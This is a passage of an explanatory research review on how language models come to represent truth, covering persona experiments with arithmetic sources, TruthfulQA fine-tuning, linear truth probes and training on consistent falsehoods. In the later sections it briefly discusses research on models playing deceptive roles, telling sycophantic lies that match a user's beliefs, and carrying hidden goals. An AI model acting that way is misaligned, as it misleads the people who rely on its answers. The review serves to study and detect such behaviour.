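The second experiment addresses this problem by measuring what the network does with a combination of source and operator it has never seen. Of the seven sources, A, B and C use all four operators in the training data, while D, E, F and G use only the first three. D is untruthful on all three, E is truthful on one, F on two and G on all three. Joshi and colleagues then tested how the network answers for D, E, F and G on the fourth operator.

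In the version with a truthful group, A and B are truthful on all four operators and C is untruthful on all four. The network generalized G's truthfulness and D's untruthfulness to the fourth operator. Its results for E and F varied more from run to run. In the version without a truthful group, A, B and C are each truthful on two of the four operators. The probability of the true answer was then close to 0 in some runs and close to 1 in others. Joshi and colleagues ran each version only four times, with new operator definitions each time, but the contrast between the versions is large.

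Why would a network continue G untruthfully, when G was truthful on everything it said in training? One way this can happen is for the network to treat a new source like the most similar source it knows. Here is one arrangement that fits the description of the second version:

| Source | Operator 1 | Operator 2 | Operator 3 | Operator 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | true | false | false |
| B | false | false | true | true |
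| G | true | true | true | ? |
| D | false | false | false | ? |

G agrees with A on two operators and with B on one, so its nearest match is A, which is untruthful on the fourth operator. D is closer to B, which is truthful on the fourth. The same pattern holds for any arrangement, because a source that is truthful on exactly two operators, including the fourth, is truthful on only one of the first three. G's nearest match is therefore always untruthful on the fourth operator, and D's is always truthful on it.

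The evidence can strongly favour the wrong match. Suppose truthful sources use the true reading 90% of the time and untruthful ones 10%, and an ideal predictor has only two hypotheses, that G is exactly like A or exactly like B. Each equation from G on operator 1 or 2 adds an average of 1.76 nats in favour of A, and each one on operator 3 subtracts the same amount. After two equations on each operator, the average evidence favours A by 34 to 1, and the predictor gives the true answer on operator 4 a probability of about 12%. More equations from G only make this worse. The same failure occurs with the 75% reliable source that a model can only represent as 90% or 60% reliable.

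Nearest-match generalisation explains the runs where the true answer got almost no probability, but not those where it got nearly all of it. A trained network isn't limited to copying one source's whole profile. Without a truthful group, little in the data connects the true reading of one operator with the true reading of another, so the connections a network makes may depend on incidental details such as how the operators are defined.

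### What the arithmetic leaves out

The result doesn't depend on which readings are labelled "true". If we swap the labels, the same equations describe two sources that share a full set of errors and one source that is right about everything. The network would generalise in the same way, and would predict that a source that shares the first three errors also shares the fourth. The Dawid–Skene model has the same mirror-image problem. The experiment shows that a network can learn a group whose members answer alike, and it could do this with any consistent set of answers.

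Wrong answers in real text often differ from one another, which may give truth an advantage. Truth lacks that advantage in the arithmetic experiment because each operator has only one false reading, so all wrong answers to a problem are the same. Experiments that train networks on consistent and inconsistent errors can test how much this matters.

Joshi and colleagues acknowledge several other simplifications. The true and false readings are about equally hard to compute, whereas in real text one may be easier to learn. Truthful sources agree on nearly everything, which real ones do not. And a token names each source, so the network never has to work out who is speaking from style or content. At test time the prompt is a single unfinished equation, and everything the network has learned about G is already in its weights. The experiment therefore tests whether networks form groups in training,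 and leaves open whether they can place an unnamed source in a group from its text. (Names aren't essential to tracking truth, since a one-layer transformer can do it without named sources or differences in style.)

### Two answers in one network

Joshi and colleagues also asked whether the network first picks a group and then computes that group's answer, or computes both answers and then picks one. They trained one linear probe on the last layer to predict the true answer and another to predict the false one. Since answers can have several digits, each probe predicted only the first digit where the two answers differ. As controls, they trained probes to predict the answer given by an unrelated operator.

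On the unseen fourth operator, the first probe found the true answer 93% of the time for D, the least truthful source, and 100% of the time for G. The second probe found the false answer 96% of the time for D and 79% for G. The controls scored 45–48% for the true answer and 24–25% for the false one. So the network appears to hold both answers, whichever source is speaking. Joshi and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, can make a model more truthful, since it only has to change which answer the model outputs.

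That explanation is plausible, but the probe results don't establish it. A probe can show that the network contains information, but only an intervention on the network's activity could show that it uses that information to choose an answer. The network had also never seen that source answer these equations, so it may have kept both answers because it was unsure which one the source would give.

Something similar occurs in real language models. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to predict the right answer and another to predict the answer the model was about to give. The probe for the model's answer was often more than 90% accurate. The probe for the right answer was correct more often than the model itself, so the models sometimes contained information about the right answer when they gave a wrong one.

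### Alpaca and TruthfulQA

For evidence from ordinary text, Joshi and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a test built on popular misconceptions, and Alpaca, a small instruction-following model from 2023. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the test's 817 questions, which cover 38 categories. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, a trend that has since reversed. One explanation *TruthfulQA* gives for the original trend is that larger models are better at learning the training text, including its misconceptions.

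Joshi and colleagues first tested whether Alpaca's internal activity can be used to predict, before it starts writing, whether its answer will be truthful. They trained a linear probe on the activity at the last token of the prompt for half the questions and tested it on the other half. GPT-judge, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to assess truthfulness, labeled the answers. Over 20 random splits, the probe reached a weighted F1 score of about 65% at layer 17. F1 combines how many of a classifier's detections are right with how many cases it finds, and the weighted version averages over the two classes. A probe on the instruction before the question did no better than guessing, and scores rose as Alpaca processed more of the question.

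The probe predicted truthfulness modestly better than a constant guess would. About 39% of Alpaca's answers were truthful in a related test, so always predicting "untruthful" would give an accuracy of about 61% and a weighted F1 of about 46%. The probe's accuracy was about 70%. Its F1 varied a lot by subject and was 80% on history but at most 55% on stereotypes.

In the second test, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on the true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the remaining 164. The questions are factually unrelated, so learning that blood type doesn't affect personality doesn't help with a question about the climate. They also fine-tuned it on false answers, and on the same number of questions from TriviaQA and MS MARCO, two ordinary question-answering datasets. The last column below shows results on 83 questions about misconceptions from BIG-bench, a different test.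 All figures are percentages of truthful answers.

| Fine-tuning | TruthfulQA, GPT-judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | BIG-bench, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Truthful fine-tuning worked about as well on categories of question that Joshi and colleagues had left out of the training data. Training on a fifth of the data was as effective as training on all of it, and putting about 20 examples in the prompt also helped substantially. We would expect such fast learning if Alpaca already had a truthful way of answering and the examples only made it more likely to use it.

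The controls fit the hypothesis only in part. Joshi and colleagues expected no change from ordinary trivia, because it involves no common misconceptions and so can't separate careful sources from careless ones. But fine-tuning Alpaca on correct answers from TriviaQA lowered its share of truthful answers to another kind of question from 39% to 24%, more than the margins of error can explain. Perhaps the short factual answers taught Alpaca to accept a question's premise.

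The gain from truthful fine-tuning also looks smaller on measures other than GPT-judge. Human judges put it at 26 percentage points, compared with 35 from GPT-judge. On the BIG-bench questions it was only five points, with a margin of error of more than ten points on each figure. Untruthful fine-tuning had a clear effect on those questions, so there is considerably better evidence that untruthfulness transfers to another test than that truthfulness does.

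### Passing a truth test without reading the question

Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and the right reply is often "no". Joshi and colleagues mention this in a footnote. The web page for the later work *Judging by the Cover* reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. An opening negation therefore gives 1.4 nats of evidence that an answer is true, whatever the question.

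The benchmark's multiple-choice version had a different flaw. TurnTrout (2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that simple rules could in theory reach 79.6% on it with the question hidden. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) replied in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* with a version that pairs one true answer with one false one. Nearly all the models they tested did better on it than on the old one, so clues in the extra options had probably not helped the models much. Evans and colleagues also note that the highest-scoring models are now often the most capable ones, and that scores appear to improve with model size even before any chatbot training.

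Surface cues remain in the paired version. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) described each answer by six features of its wording, related to negation, hedging and length. A simple classifier that saw only these features, and not the questions, picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy. They then used TruthfulQA's answers to train classifiers on the internal activity of nine models, and tested them on 131 new pairs in which the false answer was worded like a typical true one. Guessing would score 50%. The classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B scored 27%, and 45% when trained on 476 pairs chosen to balance the cues.

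None of this shows that Alpaca relied on such cues. Alpaca generated its own answers and human judges rated their truth, so a bare "no" would not always have been marked true. But the policy "contradict the question's assumption" transfers between unrelated topics, takes few examples to learn, and raises scores on TruthfulQA. A model can follow it without representing a truthful source. Fine-tuning on the balanced pairs and testing on questions whose assumptions are true would help distinguish the two explanations.

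### Knowing the answer and knowing the speaker

The success of the probe on Alpaca's processing of the question may also have other explanations. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, argue that much of the success of such probes comes from information in the question alone. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a probe can predict its errors by recognising the subject. Joshi and colleagues found that their probe beat guessing within most topics, so topic alone can't explain its success, but the probe could still be relying on the type or phrasing of the question.

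*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that something internal is involved. The researchers trained question-only probes on trivia in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted success on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals better than classifiers given only the question's text. The probes failed on school mathematics problems.

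But the quantity that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found seems closer to confidence than to a persona, because it was strongly related to whether a model replied "I don't know". *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) similarly argues that internal activity reflects whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, and that false answers are hard to detect when they come from the same recall process as correct ones. Familiar misconceptions are probably recalled this way. A model can fail on TruthfulQA because it doesn't know the answer, or because it knows the answer but continues the text as someone who believes the myth. Only the second kind of failure would support the persona hypothesis, and the Alpaca probe can't distinguish between them.

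### Honest and deceptive roles in newer models

Work on more recent models gives the first part of the hypothesis some support. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, instructed two Llama models to play eight deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. They averaged each model's internal activity for each role. The honest and deceptive roles separated along the direction of greatest variation between these averages, with the default assistant near the honest end. This direction also helped detect deception in datasets not used to find it. These models have a shared representation of honest roles. But the instructions specified which role to play, so the models didn't have to infer it from a text's accuracy.

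It is less clear whether truth itself has a shared representation. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of true and false statement in Llama-3.3-70B, including facts, logic and fiction. A probe trained on one kind worked well on the others, but these probes were close to chance at detecting sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to match the user's belief. A probe trained on all the data together worked in every case, so a general direction exists. However, pushing the model's activity along that direction made its answers slightly worse, while pushing along directions specific to one kind of truth improved them. This fits poorly with the persona hypothesis, which needs the shared feature to affect what the model writes.

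Fine-tuning on honesty still seems to transfer between topics. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trained "honest personas" in Gemma and Qwen models to report problems such as sycophancy and hidden goals, and these personas generalised well to problems outside their training, except for fabricated statistics. The suggested reason for the exception is that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false, so an honest persona has nothing to report.

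The name tokens in the arithmetic experiment may matter less than they seemed to. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) induces personas by putting facts about a character in the prompt as examples. Developers also train chatbots to speak as one assistant, which makes it harder to compare them with the sources in their original training text.

This evidence supports the first part of the persona hypothesis better than the second. Networks do group sources that behave alike, and they carry behaviour over from one member of a group to another. It is much less certain that truthful sources in ordinary text form such a group because they are truthful, rather than because they are formal, well informed or quick to contradict a myth. Joshi and colleagues say they don't know which features define the group or whether those features are spurious. Their definition of a persona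 is also broad enough to cover a model that learned from forum comments which posts were true, so it is hard to name a result that would refute the hypothesis. A sharper test would use unnamed sources whose style and accuracy vary independently, and check whether a network groups them by accuracy.

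## The one-layer transformer that tracks whether its context is true

In the arithmetic experiment, every equation carried its source's name, so a network could learn which sources were truthful and rely on their names. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) removed the names and any differences in style, so the network could use only the claims. Their one-layer transformer still learned to detect whether the claim it had just processed was true and to adjust its next prediction accordingly. The network is small enough that they could trace how it does this.

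The one-layer transformer was built to explain linear truth directions. A transformer's internal activity at each token is a vector, a long list of numbers. In many language models, researchers have found a weighted sum of those numbers that is high for true statements and low for false ones, across a range of subjects. The weights define a direction in the space of vectors. It isn't obvious why training on next-word prediction should produce such a direction.

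### The truth co-occurrence hypothesis

Ravfogel and colleagues start from the hypothesis that true statements in text tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A network that recognises the first falsehood can therefore predict the second better. The persona hypothesis would explain this pattern, but the co-occurrence hypothesis is only about the text, not who wrote it.

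Ravfogel and colleagues take their evidence from the corpus in *MAVEN-Fact* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which labels whether each event mentioned in a document happened. They used the 71,274 events in 2,913 articles that were labeled certainly true or certainly false. Of these, 2.09% were certainly false. Two events from the same article were both certainly false 0.090% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected if the labels were independent. So if one event in an article is certainly false, the probability that another one is too rises from 2.1% to about 4.3%.

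The clustering is statistically solid, but the events that cluster are ones the text says didn't happen, not false claims. Annotators mark such events as "certainly false" and are instructed to ignore outside knowledge. In one example from Li and colleagues, a driver brakes but is unable to stop in time. The stopping is "certainly false", though the sentence may be accurate. An honest report of a failed rescue could contain several such events. One annotation rule also passes the label from an event to its preconditions, which automatically adds some clustering. The documents come from Wikipedia, the source of the underlying dataset, *MAVEN* (2020), although Ravfogel and colleagues call them news articles.

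The hypothesis is still plausible. Dong and colleagues estimated that websites differ in accuracy, which is better evidence for it than these labels. A direct test would need a corpus of fact-checked claims, grouped by document.

### Two facts and one hidden bit

The training data are designed to make the hypothesis true. Each sequence has four tokens: a subject $x$, its answer $y$, a second subject $x'$ and its answer $y'$. For example, a sequence could be "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Every subject $x$ has one right answer, $g(x)$. A hidden bit $T$ equals 1 with probability $\rho$. When $T = 1$, both answers in the sequence are right. Otherwise, the generator draws both at random from the set of possible answers, $A$.

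How much does a network gain by tracking $T$? Suppose it has memorised every right answer but ignores the first claim when it predicts the second. The best it can do is to give the right answer a probability of $a=\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{|A|}$ and each wrong one $b=\frac{1-\rho}{|A|}$, for an average loss of

$$-a\ln a-(|A|-1)\,b\ln b$$

A network that knows $T$ loses nothing on true sequences and $\ln|A|$ on false ones, or $(1-\rho)\ln|A|$ on average. As the number of possible answers grows, the difference between the two losses approaches

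$$H(\rho)=-\rho\ln\rho-(1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$$

which is the binary entropy of $\rho$, the uncertainty about the bit itself. It is largest at $\rho=0.5$, where tracking the bit saves 0.69 nats per sequence. At $\rho=0.99$, the setting of the main experiments, it saves 0.056.

Most of that small reduction in loss comes from the rare false sequences. With 512 possible answers, the loss on a typical false answer is 10.8 nats for a network that ignores $T$ and 6.2 for one that uses it. Using $T$ therefore reduces the loss by 4.6 nats on one sequence in a hundred, and by 0.01 on each of the others. By the same measure, the reduction is far smaller for the Wikipedia articles, where knowing one event's label lowers the loss in predicting another's by about 0.0002 nats.

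The network never sees $T$, but the first claim almost determines it. A wrong answer proves that the sequence is false. A random draw in a false sequence is right only once in 512 tries, so a right answer adds 6.2 nats to the prior log-odds of 4.6, which raises the odds that the sequence is true to about 50,000 to 1. This is much easier than the problem in the section on hidden Markov models, where the sources were right 90% and 60% of the time. If 1% of those sources were of the worse kind, it would take about 24 checked claims to be 95% sure that a source was one of them.

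### A match leaves a smaller vector

In the simplest version of the network, a single attention layer applies a matrix $W$ to each token read so far and averages the results equally. A normalisation step then rescales the average to a fixed length. Every token has one coordinate, $e$, for when it is read and another, $u$, for when it is predicted.

Training gives $W$ a regular structure:

$$We_x=-\alpha_1e_x+\beta_1u_{g(x)},\qquad We_y=\alpha_2e_{g^{-1}(y)}-\beta_2u_y$$

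with all four coefficients positive. When the network reads "France", it adds the answer it has memorised, "Paris", and subtracts "France". When it reads "Paris", it does the reverse, adding the subject that goes with "Paris" and subtracting "Paris". The two sets of terms cancel if the coefficients are equal. If it reads "Rome" after "France", nothing cancels, and four terms are left over: minus France, plus Italy, plus Paris, minus Rome. In general, a mismatch makes the squared length of this sum greater by $2\alpha_1\alpha_2+2\beta_1\beta_2$.

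A worked example shows how the vector's length affects the network's confidence. The example network has 20 subjects and 20 answers, all four coefficients are 3, and the terms that $W$ adds for position are left out. The network has read one claim and then the subject "Churchill's nationality". If the claim was true, the network's vector has two entries of size 1, one for "British" and one that marks the position in the sequence, so its length is $\sqrt2$. If the claim was false, the vector also has the four leftover terms, so its length is $\sqrt6$. Dividing by the length shrinks the entry for "British" to 0.71 in the first case and 0.41 in the second. The network's final step turns these entries into probabilities, giving "British" 94% after a true claim and 35% after a false one.

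After the false claim, "Paris" also gets 35%, because the memorised answer about France is still in the vector. An ideal predictor would give every answer 5%, so the circuit is right to lower its confidence but lowers it much too little.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove two theorems about networks with weights of this form. The first is that the right second answer ranks ahead of every other token after a true claim, but only ties for first after a false one. The second is that a linear direction can separate true claims from false ones at the answer token if and only if the network normalises its vectors.

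The impossibility half of the second theorem can be proved with two true pairs, France–Paris and Italy–Rome, and two false ones, France–Rome and Italy–Paris. Before normalisation, each token contributes the same terms whichever partner it has, so the two true vectors add up to the same total as the two false ones. No weighted sum can therefore be above a threshold for both true pairs and below it for both false pairs, because its totals for the true and false pairs would then differ. Normalisation makes separation possible because it divides each vector by its length, which depends on the pairing. The entry that marks the position starts at 1 in every case, but in the example above it becomes 0.71 after a true claim and 0.30 after a false one, so this entry alone is enough to tell them apart.

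A third result is that, in a simplified model, three steps of gradient descent are enough to produce these weights, even if every training sequence is true. The network can thus learn to detect falsehoods without having read any. But its attention is fixed, so it always reads the first claim. When Ravfogel and colleagues let the network learn where to attend and trained it only on true sequences, it learned to attend only to the current subject, and no truth direction appeared. If false claims cluster in the training text, attending to earlier claims helps such a network predict later ones.

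### Facts first, truth later

The main experiments trained the whole network, including its attention and token vectors. The network had one layer, the data had 512 subjects and 512 answers, and $\rho$ was 0.99. Within about 1,000 batches of 128 sequences, the network had memorised the facts, and it gave the right second answer a probability close to 1 whether or not the first claim was true. A linear truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches. At around the same time, the network stopped giving the right second answer such a high probability when the first claim was false.

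By then it had trained on nearly a million sequences, fewer than 10,000 of them false. One claim is enough to recognise a false sequence, but the transformer needed thousands of false ones to learn how. Raising $\rho$ delayed the second phase but didn't prevent it, even at 0.999, where the gain from tracking the bit falls to 0.008 nats. As the theory predicts, a linear probe could separate true from false only after the normalisation step. Three-layer networks usually used a different method, checking the claim at the answer token and copying the result to the next subject.

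Ravfogel and colleagues then trained small but otherwise ordinary transformers on pairs of English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts with false variants, and found the same two phases. Each network was trained on only one kind of fact, such as where people work. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a false statement about someone's employer would lower a network's confidence in the next statement about a capital city, as a theory of source reliability requires.

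The phases are much less distinct in a large model trained on ordinary text. Ravfogel and colleagues tested saved versions of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, from different points in its training:

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Extra uncertainty after false context | Probe score for true or false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.22 | 0.59 |
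| 20,000 | 66% | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.52 | 0.83 |

The last column is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sensitivity to false context begins while the model is still learning most of its facts, perhaps because training keeps introducing new ones. It keeps growing after recall has levelled off, which does fit the toy model. However, Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation creates the truth direction in Pythia. They describe their mechanism as one possible route, probably not the only one.

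A model's truth representation may also be unstable after the model acquires it. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave saved versions of OLMo 3, another open model, a correctly labeled list of obviously true and obviously false claims. They then asked about surprising truths and common misconceptions, such as whether a day on Mercury is longer than its year (it is). Successive versions switched back and forth between judging what was true and judging what merely sounded true, rather than improving steadily. On a related test with sums, the largest model's accuracy went from 81% to 0% and back to 82% within about 40 billion tokens of training, while its scores on standard benchmarks stayed stable.

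### False sentences in front of Llama 3 8B

The co-occurrence hypothesis predicts that a language model will be less likely to state a fact after false statements. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B with sentences about which language a person speaks. They put true or false sentences before each one and measured the probability of the correct final word. The correct word was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones, a difference of 1.52 nats in log-probability. In the toy world, a single false claim should lower the log-probability of the correct answer by about 6.2 nats.

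The model's activity also contained a truth direction. A linear classifier separated true from false sentences with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. Ravfogel and colleagues took the average activity for true sentences, subtracted the average for false ones, and added three times the difference to the model's activity at layer 11. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer and partly offset the effect of the false context.

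Both results fit the hypothesis, but they could have other explanations. All the sentences concerned the same relation, so the false ones also form a pattern in which each person is paired with the wrong language. A model could continue this pattern without any general notion of truth. A better test would put false sentences about capital cities before a question about languages.

The comparison with true context also doesn't show that false sentences are harmful in themselves. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares prompts with and without added context and reports that counterfactual statements can also raise the probability of the correct response. False sentences may help a model when they are on the right subject and in the right format, and true ones may help more.

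The steering result may also be weak evidence about truth in general. Ravfogel and colleagues computed their direction from a single kind of fact, and in tests by Ying and colleagues, only directions that specific improved a model's answers. So the intervention may have strengthened the recall of languages and had little to do with how much the model trusted its context.

### Agreement with memory

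The one-layer network detects whether a claim agrees with the answer it has memorised, which is the most frequent one in its training data. That answer is always true in the toy world, but it may be false where there is a popular misconception. If most training texts say that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a network of this kind will store the myth, register a mismatch when a text corrects it, and become less confident in whatever the writer says next. Like the Dawid–Skene model, it can treat a widely shared error as the truth.

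Truth directions in larger models seem partly to reflect whether a statement matches the model's memory. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found them reliable mainly where a model can judge a statement by recalling a fact. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect from the fourth layer on. But between layers 4 and 10 it classified negated sentences almost exactly backwards, which suggests that it was detecting whether the city and country matched, regardless of the negation. This error disappeared in later layers. The directions failed on tasks that require intermediate results, such as counting how many cities in a list are in Germany. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) adds that as the share of facts a small model doesn't know rises, a single direction captures less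 of what a full probe can find.

Context can also move these representations, so they don't depend on memory alone. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that even sentences with no bearing on a claim shift its position along a truth direction. When Ying and colleagues asked a model to pretend to be a dishonest person, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored about 0.55, close to chance. A direction that recorded only agreement with memory should have separated the statements as well as before.

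Some of these shifts depend on who is supposed to be speaking. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B and then replayed a conversation in which an AI discusses its own consciousness. Denying that it had subjective experiences scored as the factual answer at the start, but claiming to have them scored as factual by the end. Scores for answers to basic science questions hardly changed. In a scripted debate between two AIs about whether they were conscious, the representation shifted back and forth. A science-fiction story framed as fiction had a much weaker effect.

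This is closer to inferring an author than anything the one-layer network does, but it differs from judging reliability. One false claim in the toy world lowers the network's confidence about every subject, whereas in Gemma only the answers relevant to the conversation changed. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a role cued by the conversation, which resembles Andreas's agents with particular beliefs more than a source with an overall error rate.

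The one-layer network also can't accumulate evidence about a source that is right some of the time. Its attention averages over all the text so far, so each mismatch counts for less as the text gets longer. In the worked example, one false claim adds 4 to the squared length of the vector. With the same weights, ten false claims in a row about different subjects would add only about 0.8 in total, whereas an ideal reader's log-odds would grow with every claim. Training on longer texts would presumably produce different weights, but Ravfogel and colleagues didn't test this.

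The network also doesn't learn what an unreliable source believes. At $\rho=0.99$ with 512 answers, conditioning on the sequence being false raises the probability of every wrong answer by the same factor of 100, so the network can learn to expect an error but not which one. In the example of the moon landing and the flat Earth, however, the first falsehood makes a particular second one more likely. A network would need training data in which errors follow a rule to learn that kind of connection.

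## Training on consistent falsehoods

In the toy world of Ravfogel and colleagues, false sequences contain random answers, so the network cannot use one error to predict the next. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) compares random errors with errors that all follow one rule. The experiments test whether a network trained only to predict text comes to favour correct answers when its training data contain a right and a wrong answer to every problem.

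The first version of the work, from March 2026, reported a strong preference for truth over random errors. By the November version, most of that preference had turned out to come from how Krestnikov measured it, though a smaller effect remained.

### One problem, two answers

The main training set has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with step-by-step solutions. Each problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In the random condition, every wrong solution has its own error, so 2(x + 3) might become 2x + 5. In the coherent condition, all wrong solutions to one type of problem follow the same false rule. One such rule subtracts 1 inside the bracket before multiplying, which turns 2(x + 3) into 2x + 4. Anyone who knows this rule can predict the wrong answer to a new problem.

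Krestnikov trained transformers with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters on these texts, and later some with up to 3.08 billion. At test time, the prompt contains only a problem. If the solutions are treated as coming from two equally common groups of hidden sources, the prompt gives no evidence about which group is writing, so an ideal predictor would give the correct answer a probability of 50% in both conditions.

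Krestnikov expected real networks to depart from this ideal because of compression. A network can store a correct rule once and use it on every problem, but it has to memorise thousands of random errors individually. A single false rule is about as compact as the correct one. If training favours whatever takes the least capacity to store, the correct rule should have an advantage over random errors but not over a coherent false rule.

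### Why comparing two answers misleads

The first version measured pair accuracy, the share of problems on which the network gives the correct solution a higher probability than one particular wrong solution. At 86 million parameters, pair accuracy was 85% with random errors and 51% with coherent ones.

Pair accuracy would differ sharply between random errors and a coherent false rule even if no network favoured truth, because random wrong answers split their probability. Suppose there are eight equally likely ways to get a problem wrong. A network that reproduces the training frequencies assigns 50% to the correct answer and 6.25% to each wrong one. It ranks the correct answer higher in every pair, so its pair accuracy is 100%, although the wrong answers together are as probable as the correct one. With a coherent false rule, the single wrong answer gets the whole 50%, so pair accuracy is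 at chance.

In the first version, networks trained on two random wrong solutions per problem, and no correct ones, still gave the correct solution a higher probability in 54–60% of pairs, a result that should perhaps have raised suspicion.

The November version replaces pair accuracy with the aggregate share, which adds up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the generator could have produced:

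$$S=\frac{p(\text{correct})}{p(\text{correct})+\sum_w p(w)}$$

A network that reproduced the training frequencies would give the correct answer a share of exactly 50%, because each problem appears once with each kind of solution. At 86 million parameters, with four training runs per condition, the correct answer's share was 59.0% against random errors and 48.8% against the coherent false rule. Pair accuracy overstated the networks' performance with random errors. It was 87.4%, about 37 points above chance, while the correct answer's share was 9 points above chance.

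The false solutions in the coherent condition are on average 0.58 tokens shorter than the correct ones, and Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall below 50% to this difference. In a second corpus, where each problem appears only once, with either a correct or a false solution, the share was between 49.3% and 49.9% on problems with solutions of equal length.

A share of 59% means odds of 1.4 to 1 for the correct answer. Because the two kinds of solution are equally common in the training data, this preference makes the network predict that data slightly worse than it could, by about 0.016 nats per problem. Bayes' rule with the right prior gives no such preference. If the effect is real, it comes from how networks learn, and the classical models of hidden authors don't predict it.

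The aggregate share has its own weakness in small networks. The gap between the two measures was 53 points at 3.5 million parameters, 53 at 12 million and 45 at 26 million. Subtracting these gaps from the original pair accuracies gives shares of roughly 12%, 22% and 36%, far below the null. A network that can't reliably do the arithmetic spreads probability over many near misses, and the share's denominator includes all of it. Krestnikov therefore regards the effect as established at 86 million parameters, on two corpora, but not in smaller networks. The effect also appeared in networks with 1.12 to 3.08 billion parameters, which had trained on less than half of their data.

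### More errors than truths

With more than one random wrong solution per problem, the null falls, because the correct solution makes up a smaller part of the training data. These are the results at 86 million parameters, from two runs each on a somewhat wider set of problems:

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Null | Aggregate share | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 88.7% |
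| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 79.4% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 76.3% |

The networks' preference for the correct answer, relative to its training frequency, strengthens as the errors multiply, even though pair accuracy falls. The excess of pair accuracy over the null grows from 6 points to 16. The odds the networks give the correct answer are 1.3 times those implied by its training frequency in the first row and 2.3 times in the last. Some of this increase is due to length, since the excess grows only from 7 to 11 points on problems with solutions of equal length.

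In the last row, the network puts almost two thirds of the probability on wrong answers, yet the correct answer still beats a given wrong one three times out of four. A model that always writes its most probable answer will therefore write the correct one, even when scattered errors are more probable in total. Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter networks wrote correct solutions to 70% of factoring problems after training on random errors and 38% after training on coherent ones. For differentiation, the figures were 80% and 57%. A network with no preference for truth could produce differences like these, because coherent errors all lead to the same wrong answer.

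*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports a similar contrast between random and systematic errors. A transformer trained on problems with 19-digit numbers still performed well when up to 80% of the labels were random. It did worse when the labels were a model's own earlier answers, whose mistakes are systematic, than when labels of comparable accuracy had random errors.

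### Two withdrawn experiments and a better one

The first version of Krestnikov's paper based its argument for compression mainly on an experiment with several false rules, in which each wrong solution followed one of the rules, chosen at random. Pair accuracy in the smallest network was 47% with one false rule, 78% with two and 88% with ten. The proposed explanation was that a network can store each rule compactly but has to memorise which rule applies to which problem.

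Splitting predicts the same curve without invoking compression. With two false rules, a network that reproduces the frequencies assigns 50% probability to the correct answer and 25% to each wrong one, a margin of 0.69 nats. With ten, each wrong answer gets 5% and the margin is 2.3 nats, so an imperfect network makes fewer mistakes when comparing the correct answer with a wrong one. Krestnikov has withdrawn this experiment, and another that varied the description length of the errors, as evidence for compression and now presents both as negative controls.

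One of the corruptions that follow a single rule lost probability to the correct answer, although consistent errors otherwise keep their half. The loss can't come from splitting probability among several wrong answers, because a single rule gives only one wrong answer per problem. To keep its half, a false rule may also have to be about as easy to learn as the true one.

The selector experiment is a better test. Each problem again has several possible wrong answers, but in one version a learnable rule decides which one appears, so a network that learns the rule no longer has to memorise the choice. Krestnikov measured the aggregate share, which adds up all the wrong answers and so isn't affected by splitting. The correct answer's share fell from about 5 points above the null when the choice was unpredictable to about 7 points below it when the choice was learnable.

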